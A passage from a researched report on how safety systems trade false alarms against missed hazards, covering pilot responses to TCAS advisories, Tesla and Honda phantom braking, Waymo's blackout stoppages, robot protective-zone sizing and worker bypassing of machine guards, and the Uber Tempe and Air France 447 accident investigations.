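The figures after 8 seconds understate how well the pilots responded. The international standard allows a pilot 5 seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so a response that meets the standard can take 8.1 seconds. An aircraft that was climbing when the advisory came needs longer still, and might count as flying in the opposite direction while its pilot was already correcting. The later columns cover only advisories that lasted that long, and those that pilots followed promptly may have ended sooner.

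Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised a second method that allows for reaction time and the limits of normal acceleration. It showed pilots following 55 percent of advisories correctly at 8 seconds and 54 percent at 12. Another 31 percent of responses at 8 seconds and 28 percent at 12 were in the right direction but too weak. About 86 percent of pilots were thus doing at least part of what the advisory required at 8 seconds, which is much more reassuring than the 38 percent calculated from the same flights.

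Pilots did worst on advisories to climb or descend, correctly following at most 33 percent of them, whichever method and time Michalski and Drozdowski used. Under the second method, around 40 percent of the responses to these advisories were too weak and about 5 percent went the wrong way. Airline crews did better overall than crews of cargo, business and military aircraft. When the first instruction was not working and TCAS strengthened or reversed it, pilots responded incorrectly more than half the time, but there were only about 30 such cases.

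Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft tended to pass at a greater vertical distance when pilots followed the advisory. They see this as confirmation that compliance improves safety, though they say serious losses of vertical distance were too few for a statistically significant conclusion. The finding is unsurprising, but the radar data cannot show how close the same two aircraft would have come if the pilot had responded differently.

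### Why pilots deviate

Radar shows what an aircraft did but not why, so *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, used an online survey of pilots, which drew 3,800 responses from 90 countries. About 36 percent of the pilots had experienced at least one resolution advisory in the previous five years. Of those pilots, around 15 percent said they had not followed one. EUROCONTROL puts the share of advisories not followed at about 11 percent.

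More than 70 percent of the advisories that pilots ignored without a valid reason were ignored because the crew could see the other aircraft. This resembles the laboratory finding that people who can check an alarm stop following it automatically, but looking out of the window is a poor check. Crews may see a different aircraft from the one that triggered the advisory, or misjudge where it is going. In one case that EUROCONTROL describes, a crew continued its approach because it could see a small aircraft, which then turned and descended towards them. In another, a crew ignored an instruction to descend because the other aircraft was climbing from below and descending towards it seemed more dangerous.

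Seeing the other aircraft cannot fully explain why pilots respond incorrectly. Pilots ought to see traffic more easily at low altitude, where aircraft fly more slowly, but Michalski and Drozdowski also found many incorrect responses at high altitude. Above about 29,000 feet, 72 percent of responses to "climb" advisories were too weak after 8 seconds. Lack of practice may be part of the reason. EUROCONTROL gives a rate of one advisory every 5,500 to 6,500 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every eight or nine years. Training does not always make up for this. According to the *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots practise altitude-crossing advisories, which take them through the other aircraft's altitude, only around 30 percent of the time. About 5 percent of pilots who had failed to follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

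The wording of one instruction also caused errors. An earlier version of TCAS used "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which did not make clear whether to speed up or slow down, and some pilots climbed or descended faster instead of more slowly. This instruction made up as many as two-thirds of all advisories. The current version uses "level off, level off". It can also reverse the instruction to one aircraft when the other does not comply, if enough time remains.

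Even within EUROCONTROL's account, estimates of how often pilots fail to comply with advisories range from 1 to 35 percent. The low figures, 1 percent in Europe and 4 percent worldwide, came from keyword searches of databases, which find only events described in the expected words. The 35 percent figure came from data collected in 2011 and included the 21 percent of responses that had the wrong vertical speed. The survey's 11 percent may also be too low, because pilots chose whether to take part and may not know that their response was too weak. It is closer to the 14 percent of responses that Michalski and Drozdowski's second method classed as absent, opposite or excessive at 8 seconds. Pilots therefore seem to disregard advisories outright fairly rarely and to follow them imprecisely much more often.

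### Flying with the advisories switched off

Pilots can also suppress resolution advisories in advance by selecting a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Some do this briefly during approaches to parallel runways, when they can see the neighbouring aircraft and expect an unwanted advisory. TCAS on other aircraft then treats the pilot's aircraft as if it had no TCAS, so the two systems cannot coordinate their instructions.

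Michalski and Drozdowski checked 122,068 airline flights over 14 days, ignoring periods below about 10,000 feet or shorter than 5 minutes. On 696 flights (0.6 percent), TCAS was in this restricted mode. They believe most of these crews selected it by mistake. The cockpit display still shows nearby traffic in this mode, so a crew may not notice that the advisories are off. On another 1,715 flights (1.4 percent), TCAS was out of service, switched off or not installed. Most of Europe allows an aircraft to fly with TCAS out of service for up to 10 days, but 14 aircraft reported it out of service on every day of the period.

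These shares are small, but they include cases that voluntary reports would probably miss. A crew that does not know its advisories are off cannot report it, and nearly every flight passes without incident.

Designers can instead reduce unwanted advisories by changing how the aircraft flies. Many "level off" advisories occur because an aircraft climbs or descends rapidly towards its assigned altitude while another flies at the next level. Airbus offers one function that reduces such advisories in congested airspace and another that helps the crew fly those that remain. In EUROCONTROL's analysis, letting the autopilot or its guidance display handle the manoeuvre was the only flight-deck measure that could limit the consequences when pilots do not follow an advisory correctly.

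### An automatic recovery that waits until the last moment

In 2014, the US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter to protect pilots who black out in hard turns, become disoriented or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget the ground. The system uses no machine learning. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the recovery cannot safely wait any longer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, even if the pilot does nothing. The pilot can override it.

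Its designers set three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions. The first means that the system must not endanger the aircraft by its own actions, and the second that it must not interfere with what the pilot is trying to do. Avoiding collisions comes third because fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose. If the system kept taking the controls during normal flying, pilots would have good reason to switch it off, and then it would prevent no crashes.

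The system limits unwanted activations mainly by waiting. A warning must come early enough for a person to notice it, understand it and act, and it is often unclear then whether the pilot is about to pull up anyway. An aircraft diving at 200 metres per second descends a kilometre in the 5 seconds that the TCAS standard allows for a pilot's reaction. An automatic recovery needs almost none of that time, so the system can wait until an alert pilot would already have started to recover. If the aircraft is still diving, the pilot has very probably lost awareness or control.

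Suppressing output in this way reduces protection very little, because continuing to dive remains harmless until a moment that the system can calculate. The same approach would be much harder to apply to a car and a pedestrian, because a pedestrian, unlike a mountain, can change direction. A recovery that starts at the last moment may also start too late if the terrain map or the aircraft's estimate of its own position is wrong.

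In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, have credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Cases in which the pilot was unconscious are unusually strong evidence that the system prevented a crash, since an unconscious pilot cannot recover an aircraft. A crash is less certain to have followed when the pilot was awake but distracted. A count of saves also leaves out crashes in which the system acted too late or not at all. Without data on those crashes, nobody can calculate what share of potential crashes the system prevents, or tell whether the designers have made it wait too long.

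### Cars that brake for no reason

Drivers of cars with automatic emergency braking make the opposite complaint, reporting "phantom braking", in which a car slows sharply on a clear road. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. These cars use neural networks to interpret camera images, so machine learning was part of the system under investigation. NHTSA knew of no crashes or injuries from the problem at that stage.

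By early May 2022, the number of complaints had risen to 758. About 400 of them had arrived in the previous eleven weeks, roughly four times the earlier weekly rate. A software change could have made the cars worse, but it is at least as likely that news of the investigation prompted drivers to report braking they would otherwise have ignored.

NHTSA opened a similar investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs in the same month, after 278 complaints. In April 2024 it moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall. By then the investigation covered nearly 3 million vehicles and dozens of reported crashes. Honda suggested that some drivers who complained had misunderstood the system and its limits. Honda's emergency braking combines radar with a camera. Image recognition in such systems usually involves machine learning,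 but investigators cannot tell from a driver's complaint whether the fault lay in the camera, the radar or the rules for braking.

At the start of the investigations, there was one complaint for about every 1,200 Teslas and one for every 6,100 Hondas. This does not show that the Teslas braked needlessly five times as often, because the complaints covered different periods and owners differ in how far they drive, how much they use driver assistance and how readily they contact a regulator. A useful rate would be the number of unwarranted stops per million kilometres driven with the system on. Judging the brakes fairly would also require the number of times they stopped for a real hazard.

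Drivers feel unwarranted braking, so regulators usually hear about it, but suppressed braking leaves much less evidence. In October 2021, a faulty update to Tesla's driver assistance software caused false collision warnings and sudden braking, and the company recalled nearly 12,000 cars. Before the correction was ready, Tesla reverted some cars to the previous version and switched off emergency braking on others. That was a reasonable response if the sudden braking was endangering people in the cars behind. But if a car with its emergency braking switched off had hit a pedestrian, the crash could have been recorded as an ordinary collision. An engineer who raises the braking threshold can therefore see complaints fall without noticing any increase in missed hazards.

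### Driverless cars waiting for confirmation

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers across much of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely heavily on machine learning, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service and resumed it the next day.

According to Waymo's account a few days later, its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it should proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the power cut produced so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they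 could cross more decisively.

A check that causes little delay on an ordinary day can fail when every car needs it at the same time. Suppose the staff can answer 30 requests a minute and 60 arrive. The queue grows by 30 every minute, so after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait another ten minutes even if no more requests come in. A test of one car at one dark junction would not reveal this, because the delay depends on how many other cars are sending requests.

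The stopped cars also show that a safe state for one vehicle can be a hazard for others. A stationary taxi is unlikely to injure its passenger, but it may obstruct a fire engine, and emergency services need clear roads during a power cut. San Francisco's fire department had already recorded dozens of cases in 2023 in which driverless cars from Waymo and its competitor Cruise got in the way of its crews. Firefighters have to take the time to file these reports, and it is usually impossible to tell from them whether the delay made a fire or an injury worse.

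Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings, unlike the complaints about braking, covers only successes. It omits how many cars stopped and how long they waited, so it does not yield a failure rate. It also doesn't show how many of the confirmation requests prevented a mistake. Any collisions that the checks prevented left no record, unlike the traffic jams, which the whole city could see. If staff almost always told the cars to proceed, the company could drop most of the checks at little risk. If they often told a car to wait because another vehicle was not going to stop, dropping the checks would clear the junctions but cause some collisions.

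## Surveys and trials of industrial robots that stop too often

A factory robot can usually stop safely when someone comes near, but people who tire of the interruptions may bypass the safeguard. Most evidence of this comes from machines with conventional safeguards. The evidence on learned person detectors in robot cells comes from a few small trials.

### How close a person can come

Many robots that share a workspace with people use speed and separation monitoring, which slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it if the person comes too close. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes two production cells that use it. In each cell, a laser scanner without machine learning monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed while both fields are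 empty, and slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed the warning field. For example, if the protective field ended 1 metre from the robot and the warning field ended at 2 metres, a person 1.5 metres away would halve the robot's speed. If the person enters the protective field, a safety function halts the robot. This is called a protective stop, and work can resume after it.

The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. Its minimum size is the sum of three distances:

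distance = human approach + robot travel + measurement allowance

Let t be the reaction time of the sensor, controller and brakes, v the robot's speed and a its deceleration. The robot then takes v/a seconds to brake. Bajrami and colleagues' formula, with its terms regrouped, is

R = 1.6 × (t + v/a) + (v × t + v²/2a) + C

ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, sets the assumed walking speed at 1.6 metres per second. The term C allows for the sensor's measurement error and how far a hand or arm can reach into the field before the sensor detects it. The standard's 2024 edition also covers separation distances that change during operation, according to Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855*.

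Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it stops in 0.2 seconds. The table compares two invented detectors.

| | Fast, precise detector | Slow, noisy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Human approach | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot travel | 0.30 m | 0.60 m |
| Measurement allowance | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Protective distance | 1.04 m | 2.02 m |

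The slow detector nearly doubles the distance, mostly because of its delay. If the field surrounds the robot, its area almost quadruples.

Engineers could keep the field small by slowing the robot instead. With a field of 1.5 metres, the slow detector would limit the robot to about 0.46 metres per second. With a field of 1.04 metres, the robot could not run at all, because the distance the person covers in half a second plus the measurement allowance is already 1.1 metres.

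### How needless stops add up

A larger field makes the robot stop for more people who are only walking past. Suppose 20 people an hour pass the robot at distances spread evenly between 0 and 4 metres, and each stop loses 15 seconds. The fast detector would cause about 5 stops an hour, losing 1.3 minutes, and the slow one about 10, losing 2.5 minutes. Most of these would be nuisance stops, caused by people who have no business with the robot.

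A learned detector can also report people who are not there. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If the detector wrongly reported a person in one image in 10,000, and each error was isolated, these errors would add about 11 stops an hour. Requiring three detections in a row would remove most of these stops, but the person and the robot could come 17 centimetres closer together in the extra 0.07 seconds. The field would have to grow by the same amount, so it would detect more passers-by.

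In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) measured delays and position errors for four kinds of neural network that find people or body parts in depth-camera images. The delays alone increased the separation distance by up to nearly 1.4 metres. Within 4 metres of the camera, depth errors stayed below about 10 or 15 centimetres, depending on the type of network, but beyond 5 metres they could exceed half a metre. Uncertainty about the robot's own position added only about a centimetre.

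Bricher and Müller based their error limits on the average error plus the standard deviation, which some errors will exceed. A certified safety function would probably need a larger allowance, and therefore a larger field.

### Trials with learned person detection

Despite the delays, learned detection helped the robot finish sooner in Bricher and Müller's trial. A robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs on the same block. When the worker came close, the system slowed the arm to a speed at which a collision would stay within the force and pressure limits for the human body. With the best network, the robot's task took over 15 percent less time than with a laser scanner, and up to 35 percent less than with no detector and a permanently slow arm.

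The best network, which labelled each part of the worker's body in the image, was slow but located people more accurately than the others. Two of the other networks performed poorly when something hid part of the worker, which slowed the arm and made job times vary more. One method failed to detect anyone in some poses. A production system would need a rule for such failures, because treating a failed detection as an empty workspace could let the arm speed up next to a person, while treating it as a person would slow the arm needlessly.

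The trial involved one worker, one task and ten repetitions per method. Bricher and Müller did no statistical tests and describe the system as a feasibility study that is not certified for use. Job times include both necessary and needless slowing, so they do not measure how often the robot stopped falsely.

Slowing the robot early can replace many stops. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, tested a robot arm with a neural network that tracks a person's joints. The best arrangement ran the arm at full speed until any part of the person came within a set distance, then slowed it to a speed at which contact would be tolerable. The arm stopped completely only when the person's head came too close.

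Bajrami and colleagues ran their trial in working factories, but their learned detector had no control over the robots. Over several shifts, a camera and a neural network recorded where people walked and whether they were working at the cell or passing by. Software then replayed the paths against several possible protective fields, counted the stops each would have caused, and recommended the field with the lowest total cost from stops and slow running. A safety engineer had to review any change, and the laser scanner remained responsible for stopping the robot. The companies agreed to the trial on condition that the camera could not interfere with the safety equipment.

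In one cell, the recommended distance was 1.435 metres instead of 1.744, about 17 percent shorter. Productivity across the two cells rose by an average of 9 percent during the trial. Bajrami and colleagues contrast this with a system that continually adjusts the safety zone, for which Scalera and colleagues reported a reduction in task time of up to 26.5 percent. But Scalera and colleagues used a more ambitious method and assumed idealised detection of people.

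The 9 percent gain is encouraging but hard to interpret. Bajrami and colleagues give no counts of stops before and after the change, and confidentiality agreements prevent them from publishing the full data. Some of the gain may have come from fewer needless stops and some from other changes during the trial. They call the results indicative because the data come from only two cells. They also suggest choosing fields this way for mobile robots, which often switch fields as they move between workstations, but did not test this.

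The researchers could not recruit a third company. Potential customers worried about data protection, and even the two participating companies were reluctant to change a safety setup that had passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. A protective field that stops the robot too often may therefore stay in place for years.

### From stoppages to bypassed safeguards

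Stopping a robot can expose workers to further hazards. If the robot was laying a bead of glue or had just picked up a part, someone may need to enter the cell, remove the spoilt work and restart the sequence. If this happens several times a shift, workers have a reason to disable the safeguard. This chain of events is plausible, but the available surveys document only parts of it, and only for conventional machines.

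In 2004 the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, carried out a survey about metalworking firms. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports 940 completed questionnaires, about 65 percent of them from inspectors and company safety specialists and the rest from other people attending training courses. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37 percent of protective devices on machines were bypassed permanently or temporarily. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14 percent permanently and 23 percent temporarily. These figures are experts' impressions, not counts. The company safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

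About 43 percent of the reasons respondents gave concerned time: working faster (22 percent), pressure to perform (14 percent) and raising production (7 percent).

Inspectors also examined 202 machines, mainly machine tools and presses, on which they had found a bypassed safeguard. Bypassing took about 12 minutes on average and required no special tool or key in about three-quarters of cases. Bypassing a safeguard would be far quicker than the new risk assessment that deterred Bajrami and colleagues' customers. When workers had bypassed a safeguard for a particular task, such as setting up the machine, they left it disabled during automatic operation in 69 percent of cases.

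On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the hazard of bypassing at 2.53 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.23. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, though Apfeld and colleagues caution that bypassing was not necessarily the only cause.

DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, published a newer survey, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), which drew 839 responses between 2020 and 2022.

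| | Apfeld and colleagues | DGUV |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Metalworking | All sectors |
| Estimated share of | Protective devices | Machines |
| Bypassed permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Bypassed temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The lower total does not show that bypassing declined. The later survey covered more industries, and its estimate for wood and metal firms was 39.6 percent. The surveys also measured different things, since one machine may have several protective devices. DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, which probably attracted people already interested in the subject. Even so, 57.3 percent of them believed that bypassing had become less common over the previous decade.

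Respondents most often reported bypassing safeguards when clearing faults (63.3 percent), followed by setting up and adjusting machines (52.1 percent) and repairs (51.1 percent). This supports the idea that interruptions create opportunities and reasons to bypass a safeguard, since a machine that stops more often for faults needs more attention. It does not show that false stops by the safeguard itself have the same effect.

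Apfeld and colleagues' results suggest that interruptions matter less than other problems. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly), respondents rated the safeguard 2.6 for restricting the view of the work and 1.98 for interrupting the work. A trade press report on research by Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, *why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, also describes guards that operators found impractical and blames poor machine design.

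The devices most like a robot's person detector seem to be among those that workers bypass least. Apfeld and colleagues found that workers relatively rarely bypassed laser scanners and light curtains. In DGUV's survey, 14.9 percent of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently disabled devices such as light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure mats, compared with 45.4 percent for movable guards. DGUV explains that people find such devices less of a hindrance. A camera that stopped the robot several times an hour when nobody was there could lose that advantage.

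When DGUV asked which measures do most to prevent bypassing, 72.4 percent of respondents chose "intelligent" safeguards, which include cameras that can tell people from machinery. Such a camera would ignore a moving machine part that trips a laser scanner. But its errors would still cause stops, and the survey could not show whether workers would tolerate those stops any better than the ones a scanner causes.

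Managers also influence whether production pressure leads to bypassing. Half of DGUV's respondents knew of a superior who was aware of a disabled safeguard. Respondents in firms that tolerated bypassing estimated that it affected 33 percent of machines, compared with 22.9 percent in other firms. They were also more likely to report that it had caused an accident (36.8 percent compared with 17.9 percent). Tolerance may cause more bypassing, but respondents who know their machines well may also be more likely to know about both the tolerance and the accidents.

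EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) estimates that there are about 10,000 injuries from bypassed safeguards in Germany each year, some of them fatal. This estimate is rough at best. Apfeld and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that German accident statistics did not record whether anyone had bypassed a safeguard.

### When the stop itself is dangerous

A robot arm can pin someone's hand against a metal fixture. Bricher and Müller's robot halts when the load on any joint exceeds a set limit, which prevents the force from increasing, but a halted arm with its brakes on may keep pressing. Separation monitoring also keeps the arm still, because the person is inside the protective field. To free the person, the arm has to back away, which might hit someone else, or release its brakes and go slack, which might make it fall.

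A suspended load keeps moving after the machine carrying it stops. If a hoist moving sideways at 1 metre per second stops abruptly, a load on 2 metres of cable swings about 45 centimetres past the stopping point, whatever its weight. Slower braking would reduce the swing but lengthen the stopping distance. Braking is similarly limited in heavy robot arms, even without a cable. Bajrami and colleagues note that the drives, the fixture and the workpiece can withstand only so much deceleration.

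Mobile robots can also block an escape route. During a fire, a robot might stop in a narrow corridor because someone is walking towards it. The person cannot get past, and the robot will not move while the person is close. The fleet would need an evacuation rule that sends robots away from exits, which may mean moving them while people are nearby.

These examples are inferences from how the machines work, not findings from the trials. Such hazards would not show up in average job times and productivity figures, because they are rare and do not necessarily slow production much.

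### What ISO 10218 and ISO 14119 require

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on robots and another on complete robot cells. Its 2025 revision incorporates the rules on separation monitoring from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, and Bajrami and colleagues note that the revision refines the distance calculation. Under the 2016 rules, the robot must stop when a person comes closer than the protective distance, but may resume automatically once the person has moved far enough away. Automatic restart makes a nuisance stop much less disruptive, since nobody has to walk to a control panel. It is unsuitable where someone could be standing undetected inside a fenced cell, so such cells normally need a manual reset from outside.

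ISO 10218 also requires a way to move the robot's joints without drive power in an emergency, so that rescuers can free a trapped person. The standard does less to prevent needless stops. The reliability levels required for safety functions concern dangerous failures, such as a scanner that does not respond to a person, so a detector can meet them even if it often stops the robot when nobody is there.

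ISO 14119 covers interlocks, the switches that stop a machine when someone opens a guard. Its European predecessor, EN 1088, focused on making them hard to defeat. As Apfeld and colleagues explain, a worker should not be able to bypass an interlock by hand or with readily available objects such as screws, keys or coins. ISO 14119 also requires designers to consider whether bypassing the interlock would make any task easier or faster, and to remove that incentive where they can, for example by providing a safe mode for setting up the machine. If an incentive remains, they must make bypassing harder, for instance by hiding the switch or using a coded key that ordinary objects cannot replace.

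The surveys support first addressing why workers bypass safeguards. Where workers had bypassed a safeguard to run a machine automatically or set it up, Apfeld and colleagues found that roughly 30 to 40 percent of the machines offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) likewise traces much bypassing to machines without safe arrangements for setting up and troubleshooting. On such machines, a switch that is harder to defeat would still leave the worker without a safe way to do the job.

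ISO 14119 covers guard interlocks, so it does not directly cover a camera that stops a robot. Designers could still apply the standard's method by listing the tasks during which the camera would stop the robot needlessly, then changing the layout, the speed or the detector before making the camera harder to switch off.

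## Accident investigations in which a warning or action was held back

Accident investigators can sometimes trace, second by second, how a single suppressed output led to an injury, because they have recorders, wreckage and witnesses. Productivity figures and surveys rarely provide this detail. The five accidents described here involve two cars, two aircraft and a train. Only the cars used machine learning, which interpreted their sensor data.

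### Tempe: one second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to the car, a Volvo, and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline from the car's data:

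| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar (laser ranging) detected an unknown object, and the system predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classed her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
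| 1.5 | 43.8 | The system again saw an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The system classed her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. Steering around her was no longer possible, and action suppression began |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Action suppression ended, an alert sounded, and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turned the wheel |

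The car slowed slightly before impact only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The system had tracked the woman for 4.4 seconds before it recognised an emergency. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classed her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

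Uber's rules for emergencies then kept the car from braking hard. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, describes them:

1. The system declared an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Jerk is the rate at which the deceleration changes.
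2. For one second, it suppressed braking while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. It did not tell the operator that this had begun.
3. If the hazard remained and braking within the limits could prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
4. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

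Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking out of concern that false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. This concern was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking, but they show that test cars often have another vehicle close behind them.

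The rules were still badly suited to a real obstacle. The system declared an emergency only when braking within its limits could no longer prevent a collision, and then it waited another second. If the obstacle stayed in the car's path, the wait left even less room to stop. The car would brake hard after the delay only if the obstacle had moved or the system had revised its estimate of the danger.

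Delaying action to verify a hazard makes sense if the object may not exist, but here radar and lidar had been detecting something for several seconds. The system could not reliably classify the object or predict its path, and a record of her earlier positions would have helped with this far more than another second of waiting.

### How fast the car would have hit her

The recorded speeds allow an estimate of what immediate braking would have achieved. The following figures are arithmetic, not findings by the NTSB. The car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second when action suppression began, and it covered about 22 metres before impact. With a constant deceleration of 7 m/s² from that moment, its speed at the point of impact would have been

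√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or about 18 mph. Under Uber's jerk limit, however, the deceleration could build up only gradually, and would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The car would have reached the woman before then.

| Braking that starts 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| Full 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk of 20 m/s³ | 24 mph |
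| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| No emergency braking (recorded) | 39 mph |

At 18 mph the car would have had about a fifth of the energy it had at 39 mph, and at 35 mph about four-fifths, so the jerk limit mattered much more than it might seem. The table assumes the car was not already slowing when the braking began. If it was, and that deceleration counted towards the build-up, the 35 mph figure would fall to about 31. The figures also assume the woman was in the same place when the car arrived, although a slower car would have given her a little longer to cross.

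Without the one-second delay, the alert and the gradual slowdown would have started a second earlier. But when the system recognised the emergency, braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the rule against braking only to reduce severity would still have applied. The car needed about 40 metres to stop from that speed within those limits, so the system would have had to recognise the danger about two seconds before impact instead of 1.2.

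The car could brake harder than Uber's software allowed. According to the NTSB, police determined that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². If it had braked that hard immediately, it would have stopped in just under 21 metres, barely short of the woman. With an extra delay of a tenth of a second, it would have reached her.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, since the simulation assumed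 ideal sensors and Volvo was testing its own product. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian function was meant to work.

### What the NTSB concluded about Tempe

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. Her phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again with about 1 second left. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

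The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching automation that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited two other contributing factors, that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of automated vehicle testing was weak.

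The NTSB did not include action suppression in the probable cause or the list of contributing factors. In separate findings, it concluded that the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads, and that switching off Volvo's systems removed a layer of protection. This seems a fair account of a design whose main safeguard was the operator. But the conclusion about the operator does not excuse the design, because Uber should have expected that an operator with little to do would sometimes look away.

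An alert at the start of the suppression, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come too late to help much. The operator took about a second from looking up to turning the wheel, and the alert could hardly have made her look up more than 0.2 seconds sooner.

After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, allowed braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It also changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes, so that Uber's system and Volvo's could run together. Uber told the NTSB that the changes had not increased false alarms. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because Uber had resumed public testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. At higher speeds, a car has to react to more distant objects, which are harder to identify, and needless hard braking is more dangerous.

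### Air France 447: a stall warning that stopped during the stall

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its flight control and warning systems used conventional logic. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority BEA, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot who took over pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

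The stall warning depends on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Sensors on the fuselage measure it. If it exceeds a threshold, a synthetic voice calls "stall, stall". If all three measured airspeeds fall below 60 knots, the computers treat the measured angles as invalid and the warning stops. The designers reasoned that the sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading, and they particularly wanted to prevent false warnings.

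BEA's analysis describes two ways this logic held back the warning. The less familiar one came in the first seconds. The warning sounded for about a second at 2:10:10 and for less than half a second at 2:10:13. BEA calculated that it should have continued until about 2:10:15 and sounded again from 2:10:17 to 2:10:19. It probably stopped because its threshold also depends on the aircraft's measured speed relative to the speed of sound. The blocked probes made that measurement much too low, which raised the threshold to an angle of about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle.

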